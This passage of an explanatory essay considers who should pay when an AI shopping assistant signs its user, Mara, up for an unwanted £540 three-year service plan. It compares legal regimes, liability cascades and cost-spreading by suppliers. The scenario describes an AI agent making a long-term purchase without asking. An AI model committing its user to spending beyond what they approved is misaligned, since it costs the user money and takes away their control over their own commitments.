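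| Plan binds her, and the supplier's US-style limit applies | Pays the shop £540 and recovers perhaps $120 to $240 if she proves her case | Supplier, up to the limit |
| 14-day right to cancel | Too late, unless the shop failed to tell her about the right | Shop, if she can still cancel |
| Ordinary card and bank rules | No refund, because she authorised the payments | Nobody |
| Bank agreed to enforce a £400 total budget | Can probably reclaim her payments, but the shop may still sue her for the debt | Bank, or the shop after a chargeback |
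| ELI article 22 | Probably owes nothing | Shop, which may have a claim against the supplier |
| Digital Fairness Act, if the supplier hid a commission | May owe the shop, but can seek compensation | Supplier |

If a court cancels the plan at the start, the shop loses less than £540. If repairs under such a plan cost the shop £200 on average over three years, it loses £340 in profit, which it would not have earned if anyone had asked Mara. The shop would have a better complaint if it had already paid another company for three years of cover.

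Whoever first bears the loss may try to pass it on. Mara could claim from the supplier, or the shop could if she isn't held to the plan. The supplier might then claim from the company that developed the underlying AI model, and that company might claim from its insurer. Lawyers call this chain a liability cascade. If every claim succeeded at no cost, it would hardly matter who paid first, because the same company would always end up with the loss.

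Bringing a claim takes time and money, so whoever first bears a small loss tends to be left with it. If 10,000 households each have an unwanted £540 plan, they have lost £5.4 million between them, but few will sue a software company over £540. A retailer that had lost a large part of that sum would certainly call its lawyers. This is the best answer to the complaint that shops shouldn't have to pay first. A large shop can collect from a supplier much more easily than Mara can, and the two companies can agree in advance how to divide such losses. A small shop with one cancelled plan is hardly better placed than Mara, so a consumer rule should also let small shops claim directly from the supplier through a simple procedure.

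On Calabresi's principle, the assistant's supplier should probably bear the loss from the service plan, because it could have the assistant ask before taking on any long-term commitment. If the shop designed its page so that agents regularly picked the plan by accident, the shop could fix the problem more cheaply and should bear the loss instead. A bank can't easily tell whether a customer wanted a service plan, so it should pay only if it promised to enforce a limit and didn't.

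Banks provide some evidence that this approach works. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared disputes over cash machine withdrawals in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund a customer unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could often put the burden on the customer. Anderson wrote that American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of this. Still, British banks had little reason to look for faults that their customers were paying for, and suppliers of AI agents would be in a similar position if users had to pay for every unwanted plan.

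Suppliers could also spread the cost. If one user in 200 had an unwanted £540 plan each year, full compensation would cost £2.70 per user, which the supplier could add to its subscription price. This would rise if users took less care, or if people who changed their minds about a purchase blamed the assistant. A supplier might respond by asking users to confirm everything.

Payment law suggests a reasonable compromise. A user could bear the first £35 or £50 of a loss that the assistant caused, and more if they had approved the purchase on a clear screen. This would give Mara a reason to read her confirmation emails without leaving her with a three-year debt. This arrangement would not work if the assistant's supplier were insolvent or beyond the reach of a British court, so shops might choose to accept only agents whose suppliers carry insurance.
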